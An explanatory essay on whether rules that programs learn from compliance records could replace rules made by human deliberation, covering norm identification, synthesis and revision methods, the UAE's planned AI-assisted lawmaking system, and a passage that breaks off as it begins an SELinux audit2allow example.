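# Machine-generated norms: could rules learned from compliance data replace rules made by human deliberation?

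## What is a norm learned from compliance data?

A machine-generated norm, or learned norm, is a rule of conduct that a computer program derives from records of how people, robots or software agents have behaved. The idea comes mostly from research on multi-agent systems, the part of computer science that studies many self-directed programs or machines acting in one environment, such as cars at a junction or the heating and cooling controllers of an office block. The people who run such a system write rules for the agents to try to achieve some overall result, like few collisions or low energy use. Writing good rules is hard because designers can't foresee every situation and, in an open system, may not know how the agents work inside. But the system's logs often hold a lot of information about what the agents did and how it turned out, and since at least the early 2010s researchers have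 worked on programs that derive rules from such records.

Most of the written rules people live under, by contrast, began as proposals that a parliament, a standards committee or a residents' association debated and then adopted. Whether learned norms could replace such rules depends a good deal on how much the program works out from the data. Some choices come from the data, but a person or an organisation makes others beforehand by giving the program an objective, the standard by which outcomes count as good or bad.

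### Norms, regularities and constraints

A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, and the agent can break it. For example, a city might require delivery robots to stop at every crossing before they enter the road. Norms don't have to be written down. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) counts both rules against theft and the unstated rule about how close to stand to someone in conversation as norms.

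A regularity is only a pattern in what agents do. The same robots might all keep to the right of the pavement because their route planner happens to work that way, and if one drifted left, nobody would object. People also have such habits, such as standing back from the kerb before crossing a busy road. Adams (2021) writes of this example in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, "We have a practice of so doing, but no rule." The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished rules from habits by how a group treats departures from the pattern. Where there is a rule, members take what Hart called a "critical reflective attitude", appealing to the rule to explain what they do and criticising those who deviate.

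Philosophers disagree about how much this can explain. Ronald Dworkin read Hart as holding that a social rule exists whenever the right sort of practice exists, and objected that people can have duties that no practice reflects. For example, a vegetarian in a society of meat-eaters can intelligibly claim that killing animals for food is already wrong. Adams replies that Hart never offered a theory of what rules are, and was only distinguishing a group that follows a rule from a group whose members behave alike. That distinction is enough for sorting records of conduct, but it's easy to overlook. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) reports that much of the literature on software agents considers a norm to have "emerged" once 90% of the population has adopted it. Taken alone, that percentage measures a regularity, and doesn't establish whether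 anyone would mind a deviation, let alone whether anyone ought to conform.

A constraint makes it impossible to break the rule. If the robots' maker fits a lock that holds the wheels at every kerb until the robot has stood still, no robot can roll through and there is nothing to punish. Researchers call this regimentation and contrast it with enforcement, where violations remain possible but bring a penalty, or sanction. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test for language models around this contrast. A newcomer enters a simulated café or shop whose other occupants follow a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by. The newcomer can still take a forbidden step, but a red X then marks it for everyone to see, and its score drops by a fixed amount. So it can't discover what the community permits by checking which moves the software allows.

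The choice between a lock and a rule also affects what anyone can learn later. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes an office building where a program checks the agents' commands to the cooling plant and blocks any that it predicts would overheat the rooms. Thermometers can reveal when the program has wrongly permitted a command, but they can't measure what would have happened if a blocked command had gone through, so people reviewing a refusal have to rely on simulation and on data from similar commands that were permitted. A city that locked its robots' wheels would likewise have millions of records of robots stopping and none of robots not stopping, which would be poor evidence for deciding whether they need to stop.

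Locks are tempting anyway because they are easy to build into software. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues against turning every norm into a constraint once an activity moves online, because people sometimes have good reason to disobey, and taking away the possibility can infringe their rights and make society less safe. Even a rule that remains a norm can come close to a lock. *Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021) discusses research on Uber which found that drivers could in theory ignore the app's demands but almost never could in practice, since the app measured their compliance closely and the company could exclude them from the platform.

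### What the records contain

Compliance data are records of when a norm applied, whether the agent kept or broke it, and what happened next. For the crossing rule, one entry might show that a robot reached a crossing at 8:14, the light was green, the robot slowed without stopping, and it reached the far side with no car braking. The robot's trace is the sequence of its recorded states, from approaching the kerb to leaving the road.

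Such records can accumulate quickly. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 3,000 robots in eight countries, making over 125,000 road crossings a day and about 200 million to date. The company says each crossing feeds a "continuous learning loop" that improves perception, navigation and safety. This loop improves the robots' driving, but a learned norm would also require a change in the rule that the robots must follow.

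Slavkovik and colleagues propose a fuller entry that holds an identifier, the actor, the act, the time, the context, the evidence (sensor logs or witness reports), an account of what happened and, if the actor offers one, an argument for having broken the rule. A driverless taxi that speeds on an empty road to save time may leave the same speed reading as one that speeds with a passenger in a medical emergency, and only the context and the argument distinguish the two cases. Because the entry is designed for handling violations, it has no separate field for consequences, which a program would also need to revise the rule.

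Somebody also has to decide what counts as a violation. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) assumes a perfect judge that reads the transcript of a software agent's actions and returns 0 if the agent satisfied the norms and 1 if it violated them. Real logs come with no such judge. Before the first crossing goes into the database, whoever defines "stop" has to decide whether a robot that slowed to a crawl stopped, and a different definition would give a different compliance rate for the same conduct.

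### Once round the loop

With the records in hand, the process runs in a circle.

Once the traces are recorded, a person or a program marks each one as good or bad by the objective. The program in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) receives traces already divided into those that met the objective and those that did not, and does no sorting of its own. In September 2026, ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) carried a runner's video of several delivery robots blocking the pavement. If the objective were "no collisions", traces from that morning could be marked good. The blocked pavement would count against them only if somebody had included clear pavements in the objective.

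Next, a program looks for a rule that agents would have broken in the bad traces and kept in the good ones. It can't simply forbid the bad outcome, because agents may not directly control it. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that "do not collide" is no use as a norm for this reason. Agents do control their speed, so if the collisions all happened at very high speed, the program can propose a ban on speeding. For the robots, it might propose that they need to stop only at crossings without a traffic light. Writing a new norm in this way is called norm synthesis. Norm revision changes an existing norm, often as little as possible, since people may have come to accept the old one. In norm identification, the program only infers which norms are already in force. The newcomer in *NormGym* faces this last task, which is hard. The best language model that Li and colleagues tested completed its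 errand without a violation in 55.3% of trials.

A proposal becomes a rule only when someone or something adopts it. The rule then has to be enforced, perhaps by fining the operator or taking the robot off the street for a day. Slavkovik and colleagues keep the rules separate from the policy on penalties, so an official can waive the emergency taxi's fine while the log still shows a breach. If waiving a fine also erased the breach, the next round would start from records that overstated compliance with the rule.

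Finally, the agents act under the new rule and the system records what they do. These records capture a different kind of behavior from the first batch. Once robots roll through crossings that have lights, the system collects more data about rolling through and eventually none about stopping there.

Little of this circle is new. Ulbricht and Yeung treat all regulation as combining setting standards, gathering information and intervening to change behaviour, in pursuit of a goal specified in advance. A city does the same thing slowly when it counts accidents each year and amends its traffic code. A learned norm differs in that a program turns the information into new standards.

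The objective may not really be "specified in advance". Ulbricht and Yeung themselves report an objection from Rocco Bellanova and Marieke de Goede, who studied the screening of air passengers and bank transfers for security threats and found that the goals were uncertain and shifting. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, likewise expect a system's objectives to keep changing as new goals arise and priorities shift. People, not the data, still set the objective, but they do so repeatedly and sometimes without noticing. If the city starts to care about noise, the robots' old traces need new marks, and the best rule may change even though the robots behave as before.

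### What human deliberation involves

The alternative to a learned norm is a deliberated one. Here, deliberation means that people give reasons for and against a proposal, hear those whom the rule will affect, and decide by a procedure the group recognises. An engineer who picks a two-second stop alone at a desk, or a board that votes without discussion, makes a human rule without deliberating. Many of the human rules that get compared with machine-made ones were made this way, so those comparisons don't show how learned norms differ from deliberated ones.

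Deliberation doesn't guarantee a good result. A council can listen to wheelchair users, robot firms and parents for a year and still write a bad crossing rule. But deliberation lets people challenge the objective itself. A wheelchair user can tell the council that it has been counting the wrong thing. In the loop, nobody will hear that complaint unless somebody has built a channel for it, such as the argument field in Slavkovik's record, and somebody reads it.

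Ghoroghi's imagined building shows how a system can leave some rules to human deliberation. One such rule is that no occupied room may exceed 28 degrees Celsius. Changing that limit requires notice, the consent of every class of party, and human sign-off, because the limit protects occupants who take no part in the agents' bargaining, some of whom are unusually vulnerable to heat. Ghoroghi calls the figure "a political choice, not a physical constant". Temperature logs could show how often rooms get near 28 degrees, but people have to decide by argument how much discomfort a frail occupant should put up with so that the grid can save power.

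### Four degrees of handover

"Replace" could mean several degrees of replacement, which differ in who adopts the rule. The arguments for and against learned norms vary so much between these degrees that each section below specifies which one it discusses.

1. Data inform people. City staff read a summary of the crossing records, then write and adopt any new rule themselves.
2. A program proposes and people decide. The program drafts "stop only where there is no traffic light", and the council accepts, amends or rejects it.
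3. A program adjusts rules within limits that people set. The council fixes a range for how long robots must wait at the kerb, and the program picks a value inside that range each week.
4. A program decides alone. It changes the crossing rule whenever the records favour a change, and nobody approves the new rule or limits what it may contain.

Even at the first degree, people have chosen what the summary counts, and a council that sees only near misses and delivery times will tend to make rules about those. People stop approving each rule when the system moves from proposing rules to adjusting them. Yeung (2017), in *Algorithmic regulation: A critical interrogation*, includes both kinds of system in describing those that "automatically refine (or prompt refinement of)" their own operations. People still approve each rule only in the case given in parentheses.

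One reason to cross that line is speed. In Ghoroghi's example, the agreed summer range is 21 to 26 degrees, and an agent acting for the tenants may raise the upper limit by up to one degree in return for payment, provided it logs the change. On a hot afternoon, the building receives a request from the electricity grid to cut demand and must answer within 60 seconds. The building's first plan has a predicted peak of 27.5 degrees, or 28.7 with the margin for model error, so the checker rejects it. A second plan, which cools the rooms beforehand, peaks at 26.7, or 27.9 with the margin, and passes. The whole exchange takes 47 seconds, too little time for a committee to meet. This is a worked example on paper, and the tenants' agent relaxes the limit by consent rather than by learning from past conduct. Still, it shows that the third degree needs a rule that can change, a limit on how far it can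 change, and a harder procedure for changing that limit.

Automating the writing of rules is separate from automating their enforcement. A speed camera can automatically fine drivers who break a limit that a parliament debated, and human inspectors can enforce a rule that a program wrote.

At the fourth degree, "alone" still means that people set the objective. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, knew of no software agents that set their own goals without some overall goal from their developers. People may also keep some control. Kampik and colleagues distinguish a human "in the loop", who can intervene in each decision, from a human "in command", who oversees the system as a whole and decides when and how to use it. A city official who can switch off a program that rewrites the crossing rules every night would be in command, even if they had never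 read any of the rules.

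## How does a program turn records of conduct into rules?

A program that rewrites a city's crossing rules every night must derive them from a log of conduct. The method depends on whether the program is inferring an existing norm, writing a new one or changing an old one. In most of the research, the rules take effect without anyone's approval (the fourth degree of handover), because the traffic is simulated and a bad rule hurts nobody. The calculations would be the same if the program sent its rules to a council as drafts.

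### Inferring the norms already in force

Suppose a delivery robot starts work in a new city and nobody tells it the local rules. It can still watch the other robots. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a program for this kind of newcomer. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in. The program begins with a list of candidate norms and gives each a low probability. Whenever another agent acts, the program works out how likely that action would be if a given norm were in force, and how likely it would be otherwise. Then:

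new odds = old odds × (chance of the action with the norm ÷ chance of the action without it)

In an example with invented numbers, a program gives the candidate norm "stop before entering the road" a starting probability of 5%. At an empty crossing, a robot in a hurry would stop 90% of the time if the norm existed and 40% of the time if it didn't. One robot stops, which multiplies the odds by 2.25 and raises the probability to about 11%. After eight stops in a row, the probability reaches 97%. If the ninth robot doesn't stop, the odds shrink by a factor of six, because not stopping has a 10% chance with the norm and a 60% chance without it. The probability drops to 85%, so one violation weakens the hypothesis but doesn't rule it out.

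The result depends heavily on the 90% and the 40%, which the program calculates by assuming that the other agents plan sensibly to get what they want. The log doesn't contain these figures. When an agent walks past ripe apples, a norm would explain why it gives them up, but this inference only works if the program has information that the agent wants apples. That kind of information is harder to get for language models. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that researchers who build their own agents know how norms spread among them, while the mechanisms at work in language models may be unknown.

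Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the program in a simulated orchard beside a river, where apples grow back more slowly as the water gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms. One forbade taking apples from someone else's territory, and another required any agent in the cleaner's role to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty. A fourth agent, with a list of 68 candidate norms, watched them for 300 steps. By the end, it had assigned a probability of at least 95% to an average of 83% of the real norms. Methods that learn by trial and error from penalties are much slower and need millions of steps.

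However, only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. More data had lowered this share, which was 47% a quarter of the way through the run.

The program inferred some false norms, including one that prohibited moving while more than 55% of the river was dirty. No agent followed such a norm, but the cleaner kept the river cleaner than that, so the data contained no examples of anyone moving when it was dirtier. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such false norms "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Other errors arose because the program updates each candidate norm separately. Evidence for a norm about 30% dirt also counted as evidence for one about 40% dirt, and the program accepted both.

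The program also made the opposite mistake. The farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner in apples, but had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to do it and often failed. Because a norm that people try and fail to keep can leave much the same record as no norm, the program's confidence in this one averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps.

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, infer norms from the options that agents pass up. Their program first works out an agent's goal, then lists the other ways the agent could have reached it. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but never do, the program adds "do not travel via London" to its list of possible prohibitions. Steps that appear in every observed plan stay on a list of possible obligations. This method helps where almost everyone complies, because a newcomer could wait a long time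 to see anyone punished.

The basic version permanently removes the prohibition from its list if a single traveller changes planes in London, although an extended version can tolerate some violations. The method also assumes that all agents share a known library of plans and know the same physical facts. In Oren and Meneguzzi's example, a newcomer who doesn't know that a road is full of potholes would see everyone avoiding it and might well conclude that a norm forbids using it.

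Norms have exceptions, which a list of bare prohibitions leaves out. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, presents an algorithm that extracts the reasons why a norm does not apply in a given context, along with any reasons that bring it back into force. For instance, an ambulance may be exempt from the speed limit but lose the exemption when it has no patient and no call to answer. Without those reasons, a program learning from records of speeding ambulances would have to classify them all as violations or drop the speed limit from its rules.

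Identification doesn't need an objective, because the program isn't designed to improve any outcome. It still needs people to supply the candidate norms. The orchard program could find only norms that were among the 68 the researchers had generated from a set of predicates and numerical cut-offs.

### Writing a new norm after a collision

A program must have some criterion for what should not happen before it can write a norm that nobody follows yet. Morales (2015), in *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems*, built a Norm Synthesis Machine, which monitors a system from outside and writes norms while the system runs, without the agents' participation.

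His simplest example is a road junction drawn as a three-by-three grid. One car heads east, another heads north, and they collide in the middle cell. The designer has defined two cars in one cell as a conflict, so the machine detects one. It then looks back one step and picks one of the two cars as the cause. Suppose it picks the eastbound car. Just before the crash, that car had nothing to its left, nothing ahead, and a car on its right heading across its path, and its action was "go". The machine writes a norm that forbids any car in that situation to go. The result is close to the "give way to the right" rule that many countries have, although the designer never wrote that rule into the program.

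The method is weakest at picking the cause. At the junction, the machine could pick either car, since the crash wouldn't have happened if either had waited. But suppose a car is standing in a traffic jam and another hits it from behind. If the machine picks the stationary car as the cause, it looks up what that car was doing and produces a rule against standing still in a traffic jam.

BASE, Morales's first version of the machine, has a partial remedy. It keeps a file of past conflicts, the agent it blamed for each, and how well the resulting norm worked. When a new conflict resembles an old one, it reuses the solution that worked best. If a norm does badly, the machine drops it and blames a different agent, chosen at random, the next time the same conflict occurs. It may eventually blame the car behind, but only after some drivers have been banned from stopping in traffic for a while and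 at least one more collision has occurred.

Some mistakes can't be corrected this way, because the machine attributes each conflict to an observable action that one of the agents involved took one step earlier. Suppose a van parks near a crossing and blocks the view, and ten minutes later a robot and a bicycle collide. The machine can write norms for robots or bicycles, but it will never write one about parking, however many such collisions occur, because the van wasn't involved in the collision and parked too early.

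### Deciding whether to keep it

Once a norm is in force, the machine counts what happens next. An agent can fulfil the norm or infringe it, and either can end with or without a conflict. Morales's later version, IRON, turns the four counts into two scores:

effectiveness = harmless fulfilments ÷ all fulfilments

necessity = harmful infringements ÷ all infringements

The program scores each norm on effectiveness, which is whether the norm works when agents follow it, and on necessity, which is whether anything bad happens when they break it. If nothing bad happens, perhaps nobody needs the norm, so the necessity score helps prevent over-regulation. The program drops a norm when either score falls below a threshold the designer has set.

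In an invented example, a give-way norm applies 240 times at one junction. Drivers obey it 200 times and collide in 10 of those cases, so its effectiveness is 190 ÷ 200 = 0.95. They break it 40 times and collide in 4 of those cases, so its necessity is 4 ÷ 40 = 0.10. If the necessity threshold is 0.2, the machine drops the norm.

The machine removed the give-way norm because 90% of the infringements were harmless. This looks like a mistake. Drivers who gave way had a 5% chance of colliding and drivers who didn't had a 10% chance, so the norm seems to have halved the risk. If all 240 drivers had run the 10% risk, we would expect 24 collisions. There were 14, so the norm was preventing about ten.

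The necessity score measures how dangerous it is to break the norm, without comparing this with how dangerous it is to keep it. It can therefore also make a useless norm look necessary. If half of all drivers at a junction collide whether they give way or not, the norm of giving way does nothing, but it scores 0.5 for both effectiveness and necessity. That would clear the thresholds Morales uses in one illustration, 0.3 for effectiveness and 0.1 for necessity. A better test would be to subtract the collision rate among drivers who keep the norm from the rate among those who break it, which gives five percentage points for the first norm and zero for the second. Even this assumes that the drivers who broke the norm hadn't waited for a safe moment to do so.

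The choice of formula alone can decide whether a norm survives. BASE had used a single score, which added harmless fulfilments to harmful infringements and divided the sum by the total number of records. On the numbers above, that gives 194 ÷ 240, or about 0.81, so the give-way norm would survive any threshold up to that level. Under Morales's two separate scores, the same records can lead to its removal. Morales separated the scores partly because the norms selected with BASE were unstable, which is a reasonable motive.

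IRON also protects norms against brief runs of bad results. It blends each new result with the previous score, and drops a norm only if the recent average plus one standard deviation is still under the threshold. This wouldn't have saved the give-way norm, whose necessity could stay at 0.10 for years.

IRON also merges norms to keep the set short. If one norm requires drivers to give way to cars on the left and another requires them to give way to bicycles on the left, IRON can merge them into a norm about private vehicles, and later into one about all vehicles. If the bicycle norm turns out to work badly, IRON splits the general norm again and removes the bicycle part. The designer supplies the classification needed for merging, in which cars and bicycles both count as private vehicles.

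By Morales's definition, the machine has succeeded when the set of norms stays unchanged for long enough and every norm in it scores above the thresholds; there is no target rule to discover.

### Revising a speed limit

Often a norm already exists and the task is to improve it. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) presents a program for this called DDNR (data-driven norm revision). It works on conditional prohibitions, which have three parts: a condition that switches the norm on, a state that it prohibits, and a deadline that switches it off. For example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a motorway must not go faster than 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. A trace breaks the norm if the prohibited state occurs when the condition comes true or later, but before the deadline.

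Every journey reaches DDNR already labelled good or bad. The program treats these labels as the truth, and treats the norm as a device for predicting them. Ideally every bad journey breaks the norm and every good journey keeps it. A table called a confusion matrix records how far the norm falls short:

| | Journey kept the norm | Journey broke the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Good journey | correctly allowed | wrongly forbidden |
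| Bad journey | wrongly allowed | correctly forbidden |

Accuracy is the share of journeys in the two "correctly" cells. It counts both kinds of error equally, which may not be what people want. Dell'Anna and colleagues give an example with six good journeys and six bad ones. One candidate norm forbids four of the bad journeys and one good one, so its accuracy is 75%. A stricter candidate forbids all six bad journeys but also four good ones, so its accuracy is about 67%. DDNR selects the first. If the bad journeys were fatal crashes, most people would choose the second. A designer can give the program a different measure that weights the errors unequally, but somebody has to choose the weights.

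DDNR can change a norm in three ways. Weakening makes the norm prohibit less, for instance by raising a speed limit from 70 to 80, applying it only to lorries, or ending it a kilometre sooner. Strengthening makes the norm prohibit more. Alteration can combine the two in any way, for instance by lowering the limit but applying it over a shorter stretch. The program builds candidate norms from values that appear in the traces, then keeps the most accurate one.

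Dell'Anna and colleagues tested DDNR in a traffic simulator, on ten kilometres of motorway with roughly equal numbers of cars and lorries. They ran 100 simulations, each with a randomly chosen speed norm and 1,500 vehicles. Three quarters of the drivers always complied, and the rest ignored the norm and drove as fast as they could. The researchers labelled a journey good if the vehicle's emissions stayed below 100 grams of CO2 per second and the trip took under 450 seconds, an average of more than 80 km/h. They gave DDNR the labels but not these criteria.

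The original norms had a mean accuracy of 54%. The table gives the results after revision and, for comparison, the results when the program picked one of its own candidates at random.

| Type of revision | Random candidate | Most accurate candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening | 52% | 56% |
| Strengthening | 51% | 75% |
| Alteration | 51% | 78% |

So the gain comes from checking variations on a norm against the labels, not from generating them. But the starting point was very low. About 52.5% of the journeys were good, so a norm that prohibited nothing would have scored about 52.5%. Most of the random speed norms scored close to this because they were so loose that only around 7% of journeys broke them. That's why strengthening helped so much and weakening hardly at all. The experiment shows that DDNR can greatly improve a random speed limit, but a limit that traffic engineers had already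 thought about would leave less room for improvement.

The researchers also tested whether the revised norms fit new traffic. When they held back a quarter of the journeys from each simulation and tested on those, accuracy was still 78%. In a harder test, on traffic with no norm in force, the original norms scored 50% and the revised ones 59%. Most of the improvement had disappeared, which makes sense if drivers behave differently once nobody is limiting their speed.

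All of these percentages measure how well a norm sorts journeys that have already happened. They don't measure whether emissions fell or traffic sped up after the revised norm came into force, which is what a council would mainly care about. A norm could sort past journeys well and still do little to cut emissions or speed up traffic.

Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a case where the data would lead the program to make a rule worse. Suppose a speed limit is so low that the road jams. Every driver complies, but every journey takes too long and is labelled "bad". Because the norm allows so many bad journeys, the program can only make the limit stricter, when it would be more sensible to raise it. As with the robots whose wheels lock at every kerb, there are no records of the alternative. The researchers suggest collecting data under several different norms, and sometimes under none, which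 would mean experimenting on the road's users.

If DDNR revises a speed limit and a minimum-distance rule separately, each rule can become more accurate while the number of journeys that both classify correctly falls. The program can instead search for the best pair of rules. In the experiments, this raised a combined accuracy score from 47% to 68% but required checking many more combinations.

### Why a perfect fit is hard to find

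DDNR looks for a better norm rather than a perfect one because finding a perfect one can take too long. A program can easily check a proposed norm by running it over every trace and counting the mistakes. But in their paper on complexity, Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that finding a norm that makes no mistakes is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose answers are quick to check. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect, no program can solve every case quickly.

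The proof translates a well-known puzzle, called 3SAT, into a norm-writing task. The puzzle has many switches and a list of demands. Each demand names three switch positions, such as "switch 1 on, or switch 4 off, or switch 7 on", and the aim is to set the switches so that at least one of the three positions in every demand is met. This may be easy with a few dozen demands, but with thousands, the number of possible settings is astronomical.

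The proof turns the puzzle into traces made of journeys from the state that triggers a prohibition to the prohibited state. A journey breaks the norm unless it passes through a deadline. Each switch gets two states, one for "on" and one for "off", and whoever writes the norm must decide which of them are deadlines. For each switch, a good trace passes through both states, so at least one must be a deadline. A bad trace makes the journey twice, passing through a different one of the two states each time, and it breaks the norm only if they aren't both deadlines. Exactly one must therefore be a deadline, and choosing which one sets the switch. Each demand becomes a good trace through the three states it names, which keeps the norm only if at least one of them is a deadline. A norm that fits all the traces therefore solves the puzzle, so a program that always found such norms quickly would also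 solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

Finding the smallest change to an existing norm that makes it fit perfectly is also NP-complete, so staying close to a norm that people already accept doesn't make the search easy.

In practice, DDNR keeps the search small by considering only the eight recorded values nearest to the current one for each kind of value, such as speed. If the present limit is 10 km/h and the best limit is somewhere between 30 and 40, the eight nearest recorded speeds might run from 11 to 24, and the program would miss the best limit. The researchers tried to get round this by running the revision several times in a row, but in their experiments accuracy didn't improve any further.

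Sometimes no conditional norm fits the traces. Suppose one robot waits one moment at the kerb and then crosses, while another waits two moments before crossing and holds up the people behind it. If the first trace is good and the second is bad, no conditional norm can separate them. Such a norm can depend on whether waiting came before crossing, but not on how long the waiting lasted, unless somebody adds waiting time to the description of each state.

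### Rules written in plain language

Language models loosen this restriction, because they can write and apply rules in ordinary language. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had already suggested using such models to judge whether conduct complies with a norm stated in words, or to supply the starting probabilities for candidate norms. A model trained on a lot of text about rivers and orchards might give a very low starting probability to a ban on walking near dirty water.

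More recent work uses such models to govern whole groups of software agents. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats rule-writing as a search through possible "constitutions". Each constitution is a set of natural-language rules, each with a name, guidance on how to behave and a priority level. If two rules apply at once, agents follow the one with the higher priority. The search runs a society of language-model agents under different constitutions to find ones that keep it stable under repeated interaction and competition. This is still norm synthesis from conduct and its outcomes, but the space of possible rules is much larger than in Morales's grammar of "go" and "stop".

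*Internal vs. External* (2026) reports that a search of this kind has found constitutions that keep simulated societies more stable than ones designed by people. It compares such searches with letting the agents discuss and vote on their own rules. It also tests which rules hold up when the agents' incentives change after the rules are written. This is a harder version of the test in which DDNR's accuracy fell to 59%, because the agents' reasons for acting change as well as the traffic.

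Rules written in natural language need interpretation, though. Somebody had to decide what "stop" meant even for the delivery robots, and a rule such as "share resources fairly" leaves much more open. Two models might fill in the compliance data differently from the same log.

### What people have already decided

Before the program that produced the give-way norm could process any traffic data, its designer had to supply what Morales lists as ways to describe the state of the road, recognise a conflict, specify what each agent can perceive, infer what each agent did and identify who was responsible. The designer also supplied a grammar that determines which norms can be written, the measures for scoring them, the thresholds, and the length of time the norms must stay unchanged.

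Designers set the machine's objective when they define a conflict. In the traffic version, a conflict is a collision. Morales also tried the machine on a simulated online community, where it wrote norms in response to users' complaints about inappropriate content. The method was much the same, but the objective was different and depended on which users complained. For the language-model societies, the designers had to decide what a stable society is and which behaviour counts as destructive before they could score any constitution.

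A less obvious limit is the vocabulary available for writing norms. DDNR's labels depended partly on CO2, and a vehicle's emissions depend on how hard it accelerates as well as on its speed. But the norms in the experiment could mention only speed, distance, position and type of vehicle. Even if hard acceleration was clearly the problem in the traces, the program could not have written "accelerate gently" and would have had to look for the speed limit that came closest.

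Some thresholds are technical settings, but others are decisions about how people should live. A lorry that averages 75 km/h takes 480 seconds to cover the ten kilometres of motorway, so its journey is labelled bad if the cut-off is 450 seconds. With a cut-off of 500 seconds, the same journey is labelled good, provided its emissions are low enough, and DDNR will search for norms that permit it. Before the program can label its first trace, someone has to decide how long a lorry driver's journey may reasonably take and how much pollution the people living beside the road should put up with to shorten it.

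## Where do data already propose or change rules?

DDNR revised speed limits for simulated lorries. The United Arab Emirates plans a similar system for its entire body of law, and system administrators can already generate rules for software from logs of what the software did. In both of these cases a program proposes a rule and a person adopts it, which is the second degree of handover. Real speed limits are mostly a first-degree case, since engineers may measure how fast people drive but still write the limit themselves. The Emirati system isn't finished, and an administrator can adopt a generated software rule without reading it.

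### The Emirati plan

In April 2025, the UAE's Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build an AI system that links all federal and local laws to court rulings, official procedures and public services. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, as saying the system would track "the daily impact of laws on our people and economy" and "regularly suggest updates". The government expected the system to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%.

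A month later, officials presented the plan to more than 120 government leaders, according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). The officials said there were now so many regulations that some overlapped or repeated others, which made them very hard to keep up to date. The new system would simulate a regulation's effects before the government issued it and measure them afterwards. Human legislators would still approve and issue every regulation.

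The officials also wanted the system to enforce rules through a direct connection to government databases, so that compliance would be automatic. This could make some laws impossible to break, as with the lock on the delivery robots' wheels, and the part of the system that measures a law's effects would then have no records of violations of those laws.

In January 2026, the government published a white paper on the project at the World Economic Forum in Davos, written with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC. Its central idea is a "digital twin" of the legal system. In engineering, a digital twin is a computer model of a real object, such as a jet engine, that is kept up to date with live data from that object. The legal version would monitor changes as they happen, propose amendments and simulate their effects on the economy and society. According to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government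 launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), the paper describes AI as "an assistant and not a replacement for legislators", with people making the decision at every critical point.

*UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes the system as drafting legislation within parameters that people set, then monitoring each new law "against defined metrics". The results could lead policymakers to issue guidance or make "local adjustments" to the law. This is the second degree as long as policymakers make the adjustments. It would become the third if they let the system make small ones by itself within a fixed range.

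Which rules the data support depends heavily on the metric. Suppose the system monitors a rule about when building sites may make noise. The data will probably support longer working hours if the metric is how quickly buildings go up, and shorter ones if it is how well the neighbours sleep. Even with an agreed metric, daily tracking alone can't establish what the law caused. The sites might get quieter after a new rule because of the rule, or because construction slumped that month.

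### What the UAE had built by late 2026

The system was still in development in November 2026. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports a speech by Maryam Al Hammadi, secretary-general of the Cabinet, who said the government aimed to make the system available the following year to government bodies, legislators and legal specialists. The specialists would review any drafts it proposed. The 70% figure was still a target nineteen months after the government announced it. Al Hammadi also wanted to judge laws by their effect on people's quality of life, which would require a decision about how to measure that effect.

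UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) reports that the UAE had updated 90% of its federal legislation, but this reform came before the AI system. Al Hammadi described it as a milestone that prepared the way for the system. Until legislators start using the system, no one can know how often they would accept its proposals, or whether the laws they accepted would work better than the old ones.

A separate Emirati scheme, the Legislation Lab, already lets companies test new technology that existing law blocks or does not cover. Al Hammadi said that self-driving vehicles had passed their tests through the lab and entered commercial service, and that the government was preparing a Cabinet decision to regulate them. If officials use the test results to write that decision, this is the first degree of handover.

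In December 2026, the government also issued a decree-law on how federal bodies may use AI. It prohibits AI systems from exercising discretion in an authority's place, but lets them analyse information and prepare recommendations. According to Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026), the decree-law exempts uses that only generate content, analyse information or offer suggestions, with no independent ability to carry out tasks. A program that only suggested amendments might therefore be exempt, but the planned system probably wouldn't be if it carries out tasks by itself, as Al Hammadi's description implies.

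### Turning a refusal into a permission

Generating rules from logs is much more developed in computer security. Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), a security system for the Linux operating system, labels every program and file. It blocks a program's action on a file unless a rule allows that action for their labels. Strictly speaking, these rules are constraints, because SELinux blocks any action that would break them. But it logs the blocked actions, and a tool called audit2allow turns the log into new rules.

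Red Hat's *Allowing Access*, a guide from a company that sells a version of Linux, works through an example:

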